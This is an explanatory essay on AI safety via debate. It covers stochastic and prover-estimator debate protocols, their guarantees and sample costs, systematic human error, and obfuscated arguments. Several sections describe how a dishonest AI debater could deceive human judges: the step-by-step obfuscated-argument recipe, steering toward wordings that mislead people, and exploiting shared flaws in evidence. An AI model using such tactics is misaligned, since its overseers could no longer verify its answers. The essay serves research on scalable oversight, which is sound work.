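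This can put the honest prover in the odd position of defending a study that a language model can tell is flawed. Suppose the flaw is subtle and human readers would miss it. M relies on human answers, so it keeps the study. The honest prover's role is to defend M's output, so its prescribed strategy is to write that the study has no clear flaw. If the opponent objects, the verifier asks people, they see no flaw, and the opponent loses.

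The same post gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted New York state laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, unnoticed by the legislators who sponsored and passed them. It uses this example to argue for a second, equally competent drafter who opposes the first. But an opponent can only help if M asks the right questions. If M asks people about one clause at a time and they see nothing wrong with any clause, M approves the law, and even an opponent who understands the whole scheme cannot point to a false step.

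The researcher can also let Alice write the plan, with a justification for each step. M then checks that the justifications are clearly correct and carries out the plan. In this version, the correct answer is yes if at least one plan leads M to output yes. Suppose people would approve two plans, one finding that caffeine helps and the other that it doesn't. Alice may choose the first, so the correct answer is yes. A researcher who tries many analyses and reports the most favourable one exploits the same freedom, so the instructions for checking a plan would have to rule this out.

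### When people disagree

The halving and cross-examination protocols assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. To allow for disagreement, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also study a stochastic oracle, which answers each question yes with some fixed probability. The answers are independent, as if each came from a new rater drawn from a large pool.

M's output is now random too. M decides a language if it outputs yes with probability above 2/3 when the correct answer is yes, and below 1/3 when the correct answer is no. The theorem therefore does not cover questions on which M outputs yes with probability between 1/3 and 2/3. For example, it would not apply if the caffeine analysis came out positive in 55% of runs, depending on which raters happened to judge the studies.

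Alice has to state how likely people are to say yes at each step, because a step no longer has one true answer. Small errors in these probabilities can add up. Suppose M asks 1,000 questions and outputs yes only if every answer is yes. If people say yes to each question with probability 0.9999, M outputs yes in about 90% of runs. If Alice states 0.9985 instead, this falls to 22%, so an error of only 0.0014 per question changes the answer from yes to no. In a computation of T steps, errors of around 1/T per step can change the result.

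To limit this effect, the theorem requires M to be K-Lipschitz. Take the real oracle O and any other oracle O′, and let δ be the largest difference between them in the probability of a yes to any single question. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input,

|P(M outputs yes with O) − P(M outputs yes with O′)| < K · δ.

K therefore measures how much M can magnify small errors. For the program that needs 1,000 yes answers, K is about 950. For a program of T steps, K never has to be much larger than T, because an error of δ in one answer changes the output probability by at most δ.

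K can be far smaller if M combines the answers differently. Suppose M asks 1,001 questions, people say yes to each with probability 0.9, and M outputs the majority answer. The probabilities would have to fall to nearly one half before the majority was in doubt, so K is below 2.5. A designer who wants an efficient debate should therefore avoid plans whose output depends on every answer.

### The protocol for random judgement

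Alice argues that M's answer is yes, and Bob that it is no. They go through M one step at a time:

1. Alice states a probability p that the next bit of the computation is 1, given the bits so far.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is at most p, the next bit is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
3. Bob either lets the debate continue or aborts it.

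If Bob never aborts, the verifier outputs the last bit. If he aborts at a step that depends on human judgement, the verifier puts that question to people r times and compares the share of yes answers with p. The verifier outputs no if the difference is at least 1/(4d), and yes otherwise. Here d is 150K, rounded up, and r is 192d² times the natural logarithm of 100. If he aborts at a mechanical step, the verifier carries out that step itself.

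In the caffeine example, Alice might state a probability of 0.75 that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If her random number is 0.62 and Bob's is 0.81, the sum is 1.43, whose fractional part is 0.43. This is less than 0.75, so the debate records a flaw and M excludes the study.

Neither prover can control this draw alone. The protocol asks separate copies of the provers for the random numbers, a form of cross-examination, so neither number can depend on the other. The result is therefore uniformly random if at least one of the numbers is.

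Bob can dispute the probability but not the outcome of the random draw. In a quarter of runs, the debate keeps the study, even though most people would call it flawed. If Bob aborts when the probability of 0.75 is accurate, he will almost certainly lose. When K = 1, he loses if between 74.83% and 75.17% of the answers report a flaw.

In the protocol as printed, Alice sets the bit herself, and after an abort the verifier checks only her probability. She could state the right probability, ignore the random numbers and write whichever bit she likes. To prevent this, the verifier also has to check that her bit matches the one the random numbers produce.

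### Completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5

Theorem 6.2 of the 2023 paper gives the protocol completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. To see where these numbers come from, suppose first that the correct answer is yes. M then outputs yes with probability above 2/3. The honest Alice estimates each probability by sampling, and with probability at least 49/50 all her estimates are within 1/(8d) of the truth. Estimates this close amount to running M with a slightly different oracle, which by the Lipschitz condition costs her at most K/d, or 1/150. If Bob aborts anyway, the verifier wrongly sides with him at most one time in fifty. Alice therefore wins with probability at least

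(2/3 − 1/150) × 49/50 × 49/50 ≈ 0.634,

which is more than 3/5.

If the correct answer is no, Bob makes his own estimates and aborts when Alice's probability differs from his by at least 1/(2d). Alice can tell smaller lies at every step without causing him to abort, but the Lipschitz condition again limits their combined effect to 1/150. Including the chances of sampling error, the probability that she wins is at most about 0.386, which is less than 2/5.

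By Hoeffding's bound, a standard inequality for averages of independent trials, the majority verdict of n repeated debates is wrong with probability at most

e^(−2n(1/10)²) = e^(−n/50),

where 1/10 is the distance between 3/5 and one half. This falls below 1% at n = 231. The bound is cautious, and about 130 debates are enough in practice.

### Twenty million answers to settle one dispute

According to the theorem, the verifier makes O(K²) oracle queries. If K is fixed, this number is constant, in the sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the computation. It is still very large:

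| K | How close Alice's probability must be to the sampled share, in percentage points | Human answers needed to settle one dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.17 | 20 million |
| 2.5 (the majority vote) | 0.067 | 124 million |
| 10 | 0.017 | 2 billion |
| 950 (the 1,000 required yeses) | 0.00018 | 18 trillion |

The verifier needs these answers only if Bob aborts. But if he aborts in all 231 debates, the total for K = 1 is 4.6 billion.

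Running M in full with real people often takes far less human effort than the debate protocol. The majority-vote program asks 1,001 questions, but one dispute about it could take 124 million answers. A single full run of M is also right more than two-thirds of the time, which is a better guarantee than a single debate offers. With the printed constants, the protocol is guaranteed to save human effort only if M asks more than 20 million questions, even when K = 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the condition without constants, saying that the savings are non-trivial when K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

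The figure of 20 million samples is partly due to loose estimates in the proof. Using Hoeffding's bound for the verifier's sample would reduce it to about 3.3 million with the same margins. The growth with K² is harder to avoid, because measuring a probability ten times as precisely takes about a hundred times as many samples.

The provers must also be extremely well calibrated. When K = 1, the honest Alice needs every probability to be within about 0.08 percentage points of the truth. The proof achieves this by letting her query the oracle about 50 million times per step in a 1,000-step computation. These queries take no human time, but a language model in Alice's place would have to estimate the split of human opinion almost exactly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether provers with only an approximately correct oracle would be enough.

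### What the computer-checked proof covers

The 2023 paper comes with a proof of Theorem 6.2 in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step". The main purpose of the formalization was to learn Lean.

The formal version uses different constants from the printed one, and the paper advises trusting the formal ones when in doubt. The figures in the table therefore apply only to the printed protocol. Both versions guarantee the honest prover a 3/5 success rate. The formal theorem was announced with "soundness 3/5", which here means Bob's chance of winning when he is right. This agrees with the paper's figure of 2/5 for a dishonest Alice. Irving explained that the only important thing about the 3/5 figures is that they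 exceed one half.

The formal version also fixes the gap in the printed protocol. Its rules require the code to draw each bit at random with the probability Alice stated, so neither prover can tamper with the result.

According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the guide to the code, the proof covers correctness but not the protocol's memory use, and it counts only oracle queries as time. It requires the Lipschitz condition only for the input under debate, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. A computer can check that the conclusion follows from these assumptions, but it can't check that people behave like the oracle.

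### Judges who share the same mistake

Asking more people reduces random error but not errors they share. If nine out of ten readers overlook the same flaw, about 90% of answers will still report no flaw, even with 20 million answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that human evaluators' biases can cause such systematic errors in scalable oversight.

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed as an open problem whether debate could still work if the oracle that supplies human judgements were wrong on an arbitrary but limited set of questions, or wrong in arbitrary ways on a randomly chosen set. They noted that current practice adds a further source of error, because developers train a reward model to imitate human judgements from a limited number of samples. A verifier that consults such a model inherits both the people's mistakes and the model's.

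Later theory has often kept the simpler assumption that human judgement is a function with one fixed yes-or-no answer to each question. The 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues makes this assumption, so what counts as correct under its guarantee also depends on what people would say.

The problem is especially serious if AI systems do safety research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such research contains many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. AI agents could then produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments without trying to sabotage anything. The post version, *automated alignment is harder than you think*, lists debate among the methods that may fail here because they lack a good way to combine correlated evidence. In the caffeine example, ten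 trials might all use the same faulty exam. Readers who judge them one at a time could accept all ten, and M would count one mistake as ten independent findings.

### Letting Bob overrule some of the answers

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving proposes a partial remedy. He starts from a procedure N that would be safe if people made no errors, or perhaps only random ones, but is unsafe with real people. He then assumes people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. The fraction depends on a distribution μ, which assigns a weight to each question.

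Alice again tries to establish a statement, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob can now choose a set of questions with total weight at most ε, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If both provers have unlimited computing power and play optimally, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives every such set of changes. Chen and colleagues call computations with a similar property "robust".

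This protects against human error because Bob can choose to correct exactly the answers that people get wrong. If Alice still wins, her conclusion would also have held with correct answers. A loss shows only that she had no argument robust enough, so the statement may still be true.

For example, suppose M asks about flaws in 400 caffeine studies, μ gives them equal weight and ε is 1%. Bob can then overrule the human answers on any four studies. Alice wins if the overall result stays the same whichever four he picks.

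Bob has to fix the set of questions he would overrule in advance, since otherwise he could wait and overrule whichever answers turned out to matter. But a full list of them might be impossibly long. Irving therefore suggests taking a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, once the main question is known. During the debate, the verifier can ask Cliff whether to overrule a particular answer, and resets him to the snapshot each time so that he stays consistent. The verifier also tries Cliff on random questions from μ to check that he doesn't overrule too many. However, Cliff may have to work out a great deal before the debate begins, and Irving was unsure how much of the guarantee would hold if both provers had limited computing power.

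### Which questions the error rate refers to

The choice of μ can make the rule useless. Suppose μ covers a million questions that people ordinarily answer, including the 400 about caffeine. With ε at 1%, Bob can overrule 10,000 answers, including all 400 about caffeine, so Alice can't establish anything about it. In a reply to Irving's post, Wei Dai raised the same problem for an oracle that tells whether computer programs ever stop. The answers relevant to any one program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob could overrule all of them.

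Bob has such broad power because the assumption about people is weak. It allows them to be right about 99% of the million questions and wrong about all 400 that matter. Irving notes that trained debaters might concentrate their queries on strange questions, almost all of them from the small fraction people get wrong.

The alternative is to measure errors on the questions that trained debaters put to people. Developers can observe this distribution, but they still have to assume that people are rarely wrong on it. In another reply, Roger Dearnaley objected that a single rate doesn't capture the structure of human error. Tired or rushed people make mostly random mistakes, whereas manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction. A debater that learned which wordings mislead people would steer the debate towards those wordings, and the error rate on its questions would rise during training.

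Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε for questions that have no independent source of correct answers. Irving suggested checking ordinary judges against larger teams with more time and expertise, where those teams give more accurate answers and μ is known. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks and then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this "isn't amazing". This method gives the largest error rate that useful work can tolerate, but people's actual error rate could be higher.

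## Errors an honest prover cannot find, and the prover-estimator protocol

Even when human judgement is reliable, an honest prover can lose because it cannot find its opponent's mistake. In the halving protocol, a false claim about a computation always has a false half, and Bob finds it by running the program himself. If the program is too long for him to run, one half is still false, but he may have to guess which. Soundness then fails, because no strategy Bob can carry out in reasonable time beats every dishonest Alice.

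### Obfuscated arguments in human debates

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates in which people argued about physics problems before human judges. Barnes and Christiano selected judges who passed a critical-reasoning test but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Dishonest debaters found several ways to exploit the rules, most of which could be fixed. For example, some debaters made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, new rules let the opponent question one of the speaker's teammates, who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

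One tactic, the obfuscated argument, had no fix. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither knew where. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such an argument could be built for every physics question they had been studying.

They give a recipe. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a related statement P that is about 50% likely to be true, and argues "P" and "if P, then F". Together these imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false, but Bob can't tell which without knowing whether P is true. Alice can then defend each part in the same way, using a new uncertain statement Q for the first and R for the second. This gives four sub-claims, of which exactly one is false:

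| What is actually the case | The only false sub-claim |
| --- | --- |
| P is false and Q is true | Q → P |
| P is false and Q is false | (Q → P) → P |
| P is true and R is true | R → (P → F) |
| P is true and R is false | (R → (P → F)) → (P → F) |

After 20 such steps, one of about a million sub-claims is false. Bob can honestly say only that each has a tiny chance of being false.

A judge cannot distrust every long argument, because honest ones can be long too. An expert may know the answer from experience, but must replace that intuition with many small steps that a layperson can follow. In one honest argument that Barnes and Christiano published, less than half of the tree had about 30 claims, and the largest disagreement over any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about such a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes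 and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. A dishonest debater can also claim that a correct argument must contain an error somewhere. Nearly every step the judge checks turns out to be right, whether the argument under attack is honest or dishonest.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only with arguments in which a random search would find any flaw, either because they are short enough to search or because they can be wrong only if they contain many errors. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate covers only the complexity class MA instead of PSPACE. MA contains the problems for which a single prover can write a short proof that a randomised verifier checks.

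*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how obfuscation affects training under earlier protocols. A debater loses if it cannot identify a flaw in its opponent's argument, so a dishonest debater can force a draw by obfuscating.

### A composite number that nobody can factor

Factoring is a cleaner example. Let N be the product of two large secret primes. A fast test shows that N is composite, so both provers know it has factors other than 1 and itself. But nobody knows an efficient way to find them, and RSA encryption depends on this.

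Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these sub-claims is false, and he has to say which one. Alice then divides that interval, and they repeat the process until a single number is left, which the verifier can check by division.

For N = 8,633, Alice might use the intervals 2–23, 24–46, 47–69 and 70–92. Bob can try every number and find that 89 divides N, so he names the last interval. He can't do this when the primes have 300 digits. If he could reliably name the right interval in every round, he would end up with a factor of N, so his task is as hard as factoring. If he guesses among ten intervals in each of six rounds, his chance of picking the one with the factor every time is one in a million. Alice needs almost no computation to turn an easy question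 into these hard ones.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble in practice. The honest prover might persuade the judge that errors in a short correctness proof for the primality test would be easy to find, whereas factors of N would not. The judge could then count a failure to find an error as evidence for the proof without counting a failure to find a factor as evidence for Alice. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart in this way.

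*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers another defence, in which Bob exposes Alice's false claims to knowledge. He multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. If she confidently says no when he has put one there, he can prove her wrong. However, she might answer that she doesn't know, and Bob would then need to show that his question and the original one are equally difficult. He also can't always create a question whose answer he knows. For example, a puzzle might ask for a string that a cryptographic hash function maps to a prescribed result, and making such a puzzle together with its solution can be as hard as solving one from scratch.

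### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation because Alice must write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge, so she cannot rely on a sub-claim whose truth nobody can establish.

This works only if the full argument is short enough to write. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in a million steps, and justifying each one to a person would take another million. The full argument then has about a trillion steps. In a two-stage debate, Alice would write her million steps, Bob would pick one, and Alice would justify only that one, for a total of two million steps. But Bob would have to know which of the first million is wrong, and Alice could fill her list with steps whose correctness neither of them can determine.

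The difference in length could be large for language models. A model may have learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data, and the only justification people could follow might be about as long as the data.

### Estimating instead of accusing

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* presents a protocol that no longer requires Bob to find the error. He only has to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare Bob's position to that of someone reviewing a program whose logic is all in one giant function. The reviewer may be sure it contains bugs without being able to point to any.

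In the version of July 23, 2026, a debate of depth d works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question with yes or no. Bob states a probability that the correct answer is yes. The protocol draws a random bit with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too low, too high or about right.
3. She breaks the current claim into q sub-claims. A rule that everyone accepts, such as a majority vote, determines the truth of the claim from the truth of the sub-claims.
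4. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another. The protocol draws an answer to each sub-claim from these probabilities and applies the rule to get a result of 0 or 1.
5. If Alice said "too low", her reward is the result minus Bob's earlier estimate, multiplied by the stake for that round. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed, and if she said "about right", she gets nothing.
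6. Alice picks a sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 5 for it.
7. After d rounds, one simple claim is left. Alice again says in which direction Bob is wrong, and human judgement supplies the result.

Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's. The stakes grow each round by a factor ρ, which the designer chooses. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the opening reward is 1/4,096, the five rounds have stakes of 1/1,024, 1/256, 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the last comparison has a stake of 1.

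The middle rounds check whether Bob is consistent. If he says a claim is 90% likely but then gives its sub-claims probabilities that imply it is 40% likely, Alice can gain from having said "too high". Before the last judgement, a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate is asked for the evidence the final claim is about. This prevents Alice from inventing different evidence for each path a debate might take.

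### Provability and stability

The guarantee for an honest Alice has two conditions, the first of which concerns what she knows. Let 𝒜 be the set of strategies available to her, for example all neural networks of a given design and size, and let μ be the distribution of questions. A way of breaking up questions is 𝒜-provable with probability 1 − γ if a single strategy in 𝒜 succeeds on at least a 1 − γ share of questions from μ. A strategy succeeds on a question if it answers the question and every sub-claim correctly and supplies the correct evidence at the bottom of the breakdown.

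The intervals in the factoring example meet this condition only if some strategy in 𝒜 can find factors. Failing the condition is not a problem here, because an honest Alice would say that N is composite and argue from the primality test.

The second condition is stability, which limits how much small errors about the sub-claims can affect the main claim. Suppose Bob's overall probability for each sub-claim is within ε of its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). The decomposition is ρ-stable if his probabilities then give the main claim the wrong truth value with probability at most ρε. This bound must hold for every ε and however the errors are correlated. A lower ρ means a more stable decomposition.

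If two-thirds of the sub-claims in a majority vote are true, at least one-sixth of all the sub-claims have to switch from true to false to overturn the result. If each true sub-claim switches with probability at most ε, the average share of all sub-claims that switches is at most 2ε/3. The result can therefore be overturned with probability at most (2ε/3)/(1/6) = 4ε, so ρ = 4.

An argument that needs all of its q sub-claims is much less stable. Bob can say that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each estimate is then off by only 1/q, but the main claim is certain to come out false, so ρ = q.

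### The main theorem

Theorem 6.1 applies to questions whose correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that people could check step by step if they had enough time. L(x) is the correct answer to question x, A(x) is Alice's answer, and V is her total payoff. The theorem has two parts:

- *Completeness:* Let 0 < γ < 1/2. If the decomposition is 𝒜-provable with probability 1 − γ, and ρ-stable with probability 1 − γ for the strategy that proves it, then some strategy A in 𝒜 does the following against every Bob, however powerful. For at least a share 1 − 2γ of the questions, E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1).
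- *Soundness:* For every strategy A in 𝒜 and every η > 0, there is a Bob such that, averaged over the questions, E[V] < P[A(x) = L(x)]/ρ^(d+1) + η. A circuit of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²) can compute this Bob's strategy if each gate may consult A.

An Alice who is always right can therefore secure a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, while one who is always wrong can be held below η. If η is less than 1/ρ^(d+1), Alice gets a higher reward by being honest.

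In the completeness argument, the honest Alice answers everything correctly. She says "too low" when the current claim is true and "too high" when it is false, and she always continues with the sub-claim on which Bob is furthest from the truth. Suppose d = 1 and her claim is decided by a majority vote among three sub-claims, all of them true. At least two of the three would have to be false to overturn it, so ρ = 1.5. The opening reward is then 4/9, the stake in the only round is 2/3, and the last stake is 1.

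| Bob's estimates | Opening reward | Round 1 | Last judgement | Alice's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% for the claim and every sub-claim | 4/9 | 0 | 0 | 4/9 |
| 0% for the claim, then 100% for every sub-claim | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0% for the claim, then exactly two sub-claims false, with each pair equally likely | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In the second row, Bob lies about the claim and then contradicts himself. In the third, he lies consistently, so he has to give each sub-claim a probability of only 1/3, and human judgement exposes the error. He does worse with either lie than with the truth.

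The same thing happens at greater depth. Bob can make each error smaller by spreading a lie over several sub-claims, but stability limits the reduction to a factor of ρ per round, and the stakes grow by that same factor. An opening error of size e therefore lowers his total payoff by at least e·(1/ρ^d − 1/ρ^(d+1)) compared with honesty.

### Why Bob does not have to find the error

Now suppose a dishonest Alice claims that the number N is prime and divides the possible factors into 1,000 intervals. Bob knows that N is composite, so he gives her claim a probability of 0, and she gets no opening reward. He then says that exactly one interval contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. This agrees with his first estimate, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check either.

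Alice must now pick an interval, and Bob estimates a 99.9% probability that it contains no factor. Suppose for simplicity that the verifier can check the interval directly. If Alice says Bob's estimate is "too low", she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining one, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she says "too high". To do better, she would have to know something about where the factor is.

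Bob's estimates are good enough if Alice can't tell them from the truth, even though they don't identify the one interval that contains the factor. Formally, a test takes the question, Bob's probabilities and a set of answers to the sub-claims, and returns a number between −1 and 1. Bob's estimates are indistinguishable from the truth, up to δ, if replacing the true answers with answers drawn from his probabilities changes the average result by less than δ for every test that Alice's strategy could be used to carry out.

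This is enough because Alice's reward is a test of this kind. If her average reward, excluding the opening one, were well above zero, it would distinguish Bob's estimates from the truth. Indistinguishability therefore keeps her expected reward in each round below 2δ. The opening reward depends on how often her answer matches a bit drawn from Bob's first estimate. That is almost the same as how often it matches the correct answer, which explains the term P[A(x) = L(x)] in the theorem.

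The proof that such estimates exist starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. Whenever a test can tell his estimates from the truth, the proof adjusts them in the direction given by the test. This is a form of gradient descent, and it stops after at most a constant times 2^q/δ² adjustments. The final Bob computes his estimates by applying these adjustments, each of which calls on Alice's strategy, so he needs only a limited amount of computation beyond hers.

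Nobody can construct Bob this way in practice, because each adjustment uses the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but training would have to find him another way. Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models in the two roles in *When Debate Fails*, and the training did not produce truthful debate.

### What the guarantee costs

With ρ = 4 and a depth of 5, an honest Alice is guaranteed a payoff of 1/4⁶ = 1/4,096. η must be smaller than this for honesty to give her a higher payoff than constant lying. The bound on Bob's size contains the factor 1/η², which is then more than 4,096², or over 16 million.

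The bound also contains 2^(3q), because Bob has to represent a probability for every combination of answers. With nine sub-claims per round, this factor is about 134 million, and the product of the two factors exceeds 2 × 10¹⁵. With 99 sub-claims, 2^(3q) alone is about 10⁸⁹. The theorem therefore gives no usable bound if Bob has to assess 99 published papers in one round, even though taking a vote among them may be a stable way to argue.

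These are upper bounds from a proof, and a trained model might need much less. In the theory, q and ρ stay fixed as the questions get longer, so the factor 2^(3q) doesn't grow. Stability reduces the number of debates needed for training. If Bob picked sub-claims at random, he would need on the order of q^d debates to catch one flaw, or about 9.5 billion for 99 sub-claims and a depth of 5. With stability and ρ = 4, the number is on the order of ρ^d, or 1,024.

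### Alice commits first

The soundness part of the theorem fixes Alice's strategy and then finds a strategy for Bob in response. This corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium of a game in which Alice, the leader, commits to a strategy and Bob, the follower, sees it before replying. In equilibrium, Bob's reply is the best available to him, and Alice's strategy earns her the most given that Bob replies this way. In an α-approximate equilibrium, neither player could gain more than α by choosing differently.

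Theorem 6.2 states that Alice answers nearly all questions correctly in every such equilibrium. Let η = ε/ρ^(d+1) and α < ε/ρ^(d+1). Suppose also that provability and stability fail so rarely that they reduce an honest Alice's average payoff by at most 2ε/ρ^(d+1). Then

P[A(x) = L(x)] > 1 − 5ε.

To see why, suppose Alice is wrong on a share g of the questions. By soundness and the definition of the equilibrium, her payoff is at most (1 − g)/ρ^(d+1) + η + α. By completeness, she could have committed to honesty and earned at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1). She cannot gain more than α by switching, so g is at most 2ε + ε + 2ε = 5ε.

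For Alice to be right on more than 95% of questions, ε must be 1%. With ρ = 4 and a depth of 5, training must then bring both players to within about 0.0000024 of their best payoffs, although the payoff from a single debate can exceed 1. The smaller η also raises the factor in Bob's size from 16 million to about 168 billion. Since one failed debate can lower Alice's payoff by about 1, provability and stability must hold on all but a few questions in a million.

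*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns from debating an opponent who has adapted to her.

The result holds on average over the distribution μ, so Alice may still be wrong on a particular question, and the payoff from one debate doesn't reliably show whether she was. Li and colleagues have since given a protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee that holds for each question.

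### True claims without a stable argument

Soundness doesn't require stability. However fragile Alice's argument is, Bob can match his estimates to what she knows, so she gains almost nothing by defending a false claim. Stability is needed to protect an honest Alice from a dishonest Bob.

Suppose Alice defends a true claim that depends on 1,000 true sub-claims, in a debate with d = 1 and ρ = 4. Bob says that her claim is false and that exactly one sub-claim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. An honest Bob used these same estimates against the false claim about N. Alice loses the opening reward of 1/16, and because Bob is consistent, she earns nothing in the first round. Whichever sub-claim she picks, she earns only the 0.001 by which his estimate is off. Bob would have lost 1/16 by being honest, so he does better by lying.

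The designer could set ρ to 1,000 to match the argument, but then Alice's guaranteed payoff would fall to one in a million. Repeatedly halving a computation has a similar problem. Each claim depends on two halves, so ρ is only 2, but a million steps require 20 levels, and the guaranteed payoff is 1/2²¹, less than one in two million. The protocol then saves little compared with checking every step.

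Alice may therefore know the correct answer and every sub-claim and still have no winning argument. Training would give her little reason to prefer the true answer on such questions. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety, since the protocol still discourages dishonest answers when stability fails.

Mathematical proofs often lack this stability, because one false step can invalidate them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* raises the possibility that provers could support mathematical sub-claims with proofs that a computer can check, while the debate deals with claims based on noisy evidence. Researchers who combine many studies already test for something like stability when they leave out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. It is unknown whether most important questions fall neatly into one of these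 two groups.

The 2025 version also showed how to make an argument stable by voting over many independent pieces of evidence. But the protocol cannot check that the evidence is independent. If the pieces share a hidden flaw, the vote can support a false conclusion, so such an argument depends on independence for its safety as well as its stability.

### The error in the 2025 version

The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of the 2025 preprint. The preprint defined stability using Bob's conditional probabilities, meaning his probability for each sub-claim given the answers to the earlier ones. Stability required that if every conditional probability changed by less than ε, the probability of the main claim would change by less than ε/2.

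Correlated errors show how the old definition differs from the new one. Suppose three sub-claims are all true and the majority decides. Bob gives a 1% chance that all three are false and a 99% chance that all three are true. His overall probability for each sub-claim is 99%, which is off by one percentage point. But given that the first is false, he considers the second certain to be false, which is off by 100 points. The old definition therefore did not count this as a small change and put no limit on its effect. If the three errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time, well within the old limit, but with Bob's correlated errors it is wrong 1% of the time.

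Under the new definition, errors can't shrink from one level to the next in this way. If some set of changes to the sub-claims can reverse the main claim, Bob can put a probability of ε on that whole set, and the main claim will also be off by ε. So ρ is at least 1 for every argument whose conclusion could change, but the old theorem needed ρ = 1/2.

### How much of the problem is solved

In a reply to the 2025 post, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but said it should not change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples from 2020, and she found the paper's title somewhat misleading. The original problem was to distinguish an obfuscated argument from an honest one that is also long and depends on every step. A judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting both, and the stability requirement has much the same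 effect.

Irving agreed. He hoped for more experiments with people and for question sets designed to provoke obfuscation, because most later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, was less willing to agree. He suggested that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should learn something significant from the fact that only completeness is at risk.

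Barnes saw two ways forward. Obfuscation might be rare in practice, either because such arguments are hard to construct or because debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument for what they know. She noted that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, a new protocol might identify cases where debaters could find a flaw if there were one. For example, a mathematician can often judge a proposed lemma quickly, which makes a long proof more trustworthy than a long list of claims that a number has no factors in particular intervals.

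Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, since she could then direct the debate in ways he can't anticipate. Irving answered that the theory assumes both have the same knowledge and methods, as two copies of one model would. In the theorem, Bob gets this knowledge by consulting Alice's strategy. In training, developers might let him read her reasoning or context. Irving expected the guarantee to fail if Alice were a stronger or very different model.

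## Catching a false answer by sampling sub-claims

A dishonest Alice can hide a single false sub-claim among many if her conclusion depends on every one of them. If the conclusion would survive a few errors, it can only be false when many sub-claims are false, so Bob has a fair chance of finding a false one at random. The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 relies on this. Bob checks that Alice's argument is not too fragile and then samples its sub-claims, instead of estimating probabilities as he did before.

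### How a debate runs

Alice first answers the question yes or no, so she chooses which side to defend. The designer has fixed the number of rounds d, the number of sub-claims q, a limit ρ on fragility, and a rule that turns answers to the sub-claims into an answer to the claim above them. Each round has three steps:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into q sub-claims and answers all of them. If the rule, applied to her answers, contradicts what she said about the current claim, she loses.
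2. Bob computes how sensitive the rule's result is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity exceeds ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same computation. The next round is about that sub-claim, and Alice has to defend the answer she gave.

After d rounds they reach a question that a person can judge directly. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer.

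Li and colleagues illustrate this with the AI agent that carries out a social science project. Suppose a statistical assumption in its paper counts as justified if most of the published papers on the topic are correct and support it. There are 99 such papers, and Alice claims that 66 of them meet both conditions. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 papers do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Without reading any of the papers, Bob can pick one of the 66 claims at random, and his chance of picking a false one is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%.

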